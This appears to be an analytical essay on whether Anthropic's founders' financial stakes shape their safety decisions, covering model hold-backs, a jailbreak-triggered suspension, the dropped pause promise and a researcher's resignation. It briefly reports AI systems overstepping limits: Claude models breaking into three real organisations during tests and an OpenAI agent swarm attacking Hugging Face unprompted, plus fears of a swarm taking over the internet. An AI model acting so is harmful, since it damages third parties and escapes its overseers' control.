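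It is weaker evidence of how they would judge a faulty model. Amodei was deciding what a customer could do with Claude, and he could see fairly clearly what each answer would mean. The experiments on bias suggest that money distorts judgement most when people can honestly read the facts in more than one way, as they often can with the results of a safety test.

### Holding back Mythos

Much of what outsiders know about the cost of Anthropic's caution comes from Amodei, who listed nine costly decisions in a post on X in October 2026. He was answering Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who had posted a list of Anthropic's actions and thought its staff would have called them proof of greed if OpenAI had done the same. Calvin's examples included about $500 billion of computing deals, a team designing Anthropic's own chips, Claude's growing role in building its successors and changes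 to the company's safety commitments, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！自曝雪藏Mythos 4个月，为AI安全自断财路* (2026), a Chinese report on the exchange.

Amodei's main example was Claude Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking skills. He said Anthropic had held it back for four months (Constantin, 2026, *I take responsibility*). The company had trained a Mythos-level model by February but didn't open one to the public until June, when it considered the safeguards ready. In the meantime, it let a few partners use Claude Mythos Preview to strengthen their defences. Amodei thought Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

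A lead is worth a lot to Anthropic because its customers quickly move to new models. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reported that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old. At second- or third-quarter sales, such models bring in between $700 million and $1 billion a week. Anthropic lost much less than this by restricting Mythos, since customers could buy its other models, but even a small fraction would be a large sum over four months.

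There are some reasons to discount the sacrifice. Very large models are expensive to run, and Anthropic was short of computing power in 2026, so it might have struggled to serve Mythos to everyone in February anyway. Investors also more than doubled the company's valuation in May, while its best model was still not on general sale. An unauthorised group got past the restriction and reached the model on the day Anthropic announced it, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical newsletter by a software engineer.

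Anthropic announced the restricted release in April, but Amodei apparently did not say until October that the model had been ready since February. This counts in Anthropic's favour, because a company that held a model back for publicity would probably have mentioned it sooner.

Amodei also cited Anthropic's refusal to sell to Chinese-controlled firms. According to the Reuters report in The Straits Times, the prospectus says the company has not developed image and video generators, which it called "commercially attractive", so that it could spend its computing power on research and safety. Neither choice is clear evidence of financial sacrifice. Keeping Claude from Chinese firms fits Amodei's long-held views on China, but it also denies competitors a useful tool. A company short of chips also has commercial reasons to concentrate on its best-selling products.

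### Why Anthropic suspended Fable 5

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic withdrew its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, days after launching them. It had little choice, so the withdrawal doesn't show that the company gave up revenue for safety. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the Commerce Department had used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreigners access, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic switched the models off for everyone, presumably because it couldn't check every customer's nationality.

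The order reportedly came after Amazon told the Trump administration about a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards, according to the risk intelligence firm RANE (2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig noted that Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had not received detailed written support for the government's position. On 30 June, Anthropic announced that the department had lifted the controls and that Anthropic would begin restoring access the next day (post reproduced in Willison, 2026).

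We therefore can't infer from the suspension whether the founders put safety before money. The launch is more relevant, because Anthropic had judged the safeguards good enough and the government disagreed within days. Outsiders can't easily tell who was right. The government lifted the controls in under three weeks, which could mean that the problem was minor from the start or that Anthropic fixed it quickly. Amazon, one of Anthropic's main investors and suppliers, stood to lose money if the government acted on its report.

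### Halted tests and a delayed training run

Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during badly configured security tests, some of them as early as April. Anthropic then halted outside evaluations of its models' hacking skills. It also paused, for several weeks, its riskier training environments, which are simulated tasks in which a model learns by earning rewards. The company described these steps on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, citing the Associated Press, quotes the company as saying it was trying to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension".

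Anthropic's financial interest was less one-sided here than in most of the other cases. The pause delayed some research, but another break-in weeks before the listing could have done the company much more harm. Anthropic still released a new flagship, Claude Opus 5.5, on 22 September.

On 30 November, Amodei announced a six-week delay to Anthropic's next model. He said no incident had prompted it. Anthropic wanted to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. The company had moved several dozen technical staff from training and related teams to safety and similar work and was moving more than 100 others, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Its staff found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems,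 and Anthropic said it would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied by January, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

Tech Trenches pointed out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see when training starts. Anthropic alone will decide when the work is good enough. It had already told investors on 26 October that it had put off training a new model "for more than a month". Tech Trenches accepted that Anthropic had probably delayed something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. But Anthropic kept releasing products on time, including Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 ten days before the listing.

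Amodei also announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. He wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Häggström (2026), who had already argued that the industry should stop, called the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. If reaching the most dangerous capabilities took six more generations of Claude, as he assumed for the sake of argument, the waits would add 84 days in total.

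Anthropic also recently paused the general release of new frontier models, which may cost it more than either of the earlier decisions. Tech Trenches described the pause as a hold on some newer models until Anthropic can better detect misuse. If the pause lasts, it will affect the new models that bring in most of the company's revenue.

### Dropping the promise to pause

Under earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to stop training or releasing a model if it could not put the required safeguards in place. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that promise. The AI policy newsletter Transformer reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor (*The end of voluntary pauses*). In return, Anthropic promised to publish more, including the regular Risk Reports.

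Jared Kaplan, the cofounder who became responsible scaling officer in 2024, explained the change to Time magazine by saying that it would not help anyone if Anthropic stopped training models while its competitors raced ahead. Chris Painter of METR, which evaluates AI models, told the magazine that the change suggested methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with what the models could do. He welcomed the extra disclosure but worried that danger could grow gradually without ever setting off an alarm.

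Kaplan makes a serious argument that if the most careful developer stops, the others may reach the same capabilities a few months later with worse safeguards. But the old promise was valuable because it applied when stopping would be most expensive. A promise that lapses when competitors are close is weakest when a company is most tempted to take risks, and competitors have been close for most of Anthropic's existence.

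The change also served the founders' financial interest. Kaplan, as responsible scaling officer, and Dario Amodei, as chief executive, presumably proposed removing the one rule that could have forced them to stop, at a time when each had a stake of about $7 billion. They may have been right, but someone biased by their stake would also have found the argument about competitors convincing.

### Amodei's essay and the prospectus

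In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". One reason he gave was that AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The other was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face without anyone telling them to. Amodei feared that a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet within six to twelve months.

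Amodei proposed that AI companies give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, that companies in democratic countries agree on limits to the pace of progress, and that governments try to coordinate with China and other authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Amodei said the other two needed other companies and governments, partly because some kinds of coordination between competitors are legally difficult. He also suggested that companies could start setting voluntary standards while waiting for legislation, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reported.

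Six weeks later Anthropic published its prospectus. Mowshowitz took it to mean that Anthropic would let the evaluators in but would slow down only if the whole industry did. He also read recursive self-improvement as the core of the business plan, since Anthropic claimed that it would otherwise lose to its rivals. Amodei had written in the essay that recursive self-improvement must be pursued "very carefully, if at all". Anthropic told investors that frequent, overlapping releases were "inherent to remaining at the frontier of AI development" (Wang and Soni, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing*). It had released Opus 5.5 ten days after the essay.

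The essay and the prospectus are easier to reconcile than critics suggest. Amodei never promised to slow down alone beyond the first step. A prospectus also has to warn investors about anything that might cost them money, so Anthropic had to say that its safety measures might put it behind competitors. The prospectus did not play down the dangers in every respect, since the draft that Wang and Soni saw had about 80 pages on risks and 48 on the business. Mowshowitz's reading was a little too strict, because the prospectus also disclosed the delay to the next model, which Anthropic had undertaken alone.

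Still, an industry-wide slowdown would hurt the leading company's business much less than a unilateral one, because the leader stays ahead if every company slows equally. Amodei himself wrote that coordination would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives make the risks worse, but noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when Amodei asked everyone to slow down.

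A draft federal bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress became public in October and made critics more suspicious. According to Tech Trenches, the bill would have let only the Commerce Department ask a judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. It would also have overridden some state rules. After complaints, Anthropic's head of policy for federal affairs tried to calm the critics, and the company said it would revise the part on state law. Amodei (2026) was much stricter in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wanted federal law to act mainly as a minimum that states could exceed, and regulators to have the power to block dangerous training as well as releases.

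### Competition, reputation and belief

All of these decisions can be explained without the founders' shares, most simply by competition. A company that needs new models to bring in most of its revenue will try to avoid falling behind, whoever owns it. This explains the dropped promise and the industry-wide condition well. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quoted David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, who said Anthropic was asking investors to fund a race while acknowledging that capability could outpace safety.

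The founders have spoken fairly openly about this pressure. In February 2026 Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the company was under an incredible amount of commercial pressure and made things harder for itself with its safety work. In the September essay he wrote that a race to the bottom, "spurred by commercial incentives", could make the risks more acute, and that Anthropic had tried to put "prudence over profit". In November he wrote that nobody should rely on self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. He was arguing for legislation, but his point is also a fair reason not to take the founders' account of their own decisions entirely on trust.

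Competition explains the Pentagon dispute and the four months without Mythos less well. A reputation for safety might explain them better, if customers will pay for it. According to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025), Amodei told Fortune in 2025 that businesses want models they can control and understand, and that this was also necessary to avoid disaster. A reputation for safety also helps with recruitment. Amodei wrote in November that he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them, so that those companies will copy the practices.

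Some critics think Anthropic's warnings about AI are marketing. Quartz said Amodei's January 2026 essay also read as a positioning statement, although he warned in it that the trillions of dollars at stake were a trap. Tech Trenches listed dates when warnings came close to a launch or financing event, but admitted it could not prove anyone timed the warnings deliberately. Anthropic had so many launches and financing events in 2026 that almost any warning would have come close to one.

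If safety attracts customers, owning shares would sometimes give a founder a reason to be cautious, at least in ways customers can see. Anthropic told investors that it believes the market will reward safety, but also that the returns on its safety spending are unclear. It did not disclose how much it spends on safety. Wang and Soni reported that in a sample week in July, about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research went to safety work. That figure may understate the effort, since some safety research relies more on people than on computing power, but 6% is not much for a company whose founders think AI could cause a catastrophe.

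The founders' own explanation is that the world is safer with Anthropic at the frontier. Amodei argued in November that halting AI development would be infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might develop it first, the benefits are great, and he thinks AI can be built safely. He promised that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objected that Amodei did not explain why he believed this or why he expected to notice if he were wrong. Overall, Mowshowitz judged that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing at a cost, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes acts because events leave it no choice.

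This belief fits nearly every row of the table. Someone who holds it will give up a contract, some revenue or a few months' lead, but will not accept a rule that could take the company out of the race. A founder who cared only about the value of their shares would also refuse such a rule, but would be less likely to risk a dispute with the government over two contract terms.

The founders also believed that Anthropic must stay at the frontier before they became rich, so money didn't give them the idea. When they left OpenAI to build advanced models more carefully, their Anthropic shares were worth almost nothing. In 2022 they had a working version of Claude before OpenAI released ChatGPT, but they held it back, partly to avoid setting off a race. Their wealth could still make them slower to give up the belief if the evidence turned against it, and the table wouldn't show that.

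### Jacob Coxon's resignation

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic after four months. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that his shares would have started to vest two months later and that he no longer had anything to gain "by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". His resignation post on X drew more than 115 million views. He had spent three years working on pretraining, the first stage of building a model, at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly.

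Coxon thought many people at OpenAI had not really absorbed the risks. He wrote that people at Anthropic understood the risks well but were racing to get there first because they believed nobody else would act responsibly, according to *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, a report in the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ that printed his post at length. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but that companies under pressure to race "have to cut corners". He also thought exaggerated fear of OpenAI and China sometimes helped people justify pushing ahead.

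His account therefore supports belief as the explanation more than money. He did not accuse his colleagues of protecting their shares. Giving up his own shares makes him more credible on the danger, though he still had equity in OpenAI, and a researcher of his reputation could easily earn a living.

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Hubinger has put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He presumably owns Anthropic shares, and Coxon no longer stood to receive any, yet they agreed about the danger and differed on whether to keep working there. If shares had an influence, it was probably on the decision to stay or leave, where a person has to weigh the danger against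 everything else. But Hubinger may have stayed because he thinks he can do more good from the inside.

### Why the record can't isolate the effect of the shares or the pledge

The best test of whether financial interest affects the founders' safety decisions would be to compare a founder who owns a lot of Anthropic stock with one who owns none, or one who made the pledge with one who refused. But all seven hold nearly equal stakes and made the same pledge. They also make many decisions together, so even if one of them had sold everything, an outsider would rarely know whose judgement had prevailed.

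Comparing the founders' decisions over time isn't a much better way to tell whether money influenced them. The founders had little money at stake when they held Claude back in 2022, and billions when they dropped the promise to pause in 2026. But by 2026 they also had strong competitors, thousands of staff and customers who depended on them, any of which could have made them less willing to stop. The pledge's effect is even harder to examine because the founders may have agreed on it years before they announced it, so it's unclear which decisions came before it.

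The next best comparison is with OpenAI, which held back a new model in late September after poor safety tests, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive has no direct stake in the company, and its founders have made no joint 80% pledge, so a developer can make a cautious decision without a pledge like Anthropic's. But OpenAI had just been through a much worse incident, and its president has a very large stake, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of a leader's shares.

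The table is also incomplete. Amodei chose which nine decisions to list in October, as Calvin did with his own list. If the founders ever released a model after playing down an ambiguous test result, outsiders would see an ordinary launch. The column on financial interest is partly guesswork, because investors don't always react badly to a delay, and Anthropic's shares rose on the day Amodei announced one.

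Outside evaluators could eventually provide a better comparison, because people without shares would be judging the same models on the same evidence. METR's staff worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Tech Trenches, they reported on how fast the company's models were improving, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Mowshowitz wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given evaluators the full access employees have, partly to protect trade secrets. If, before learning the chief executive's decision, evaluators recorded whether they would release a model, outsiders could count how often the two disagreed and in which direction.
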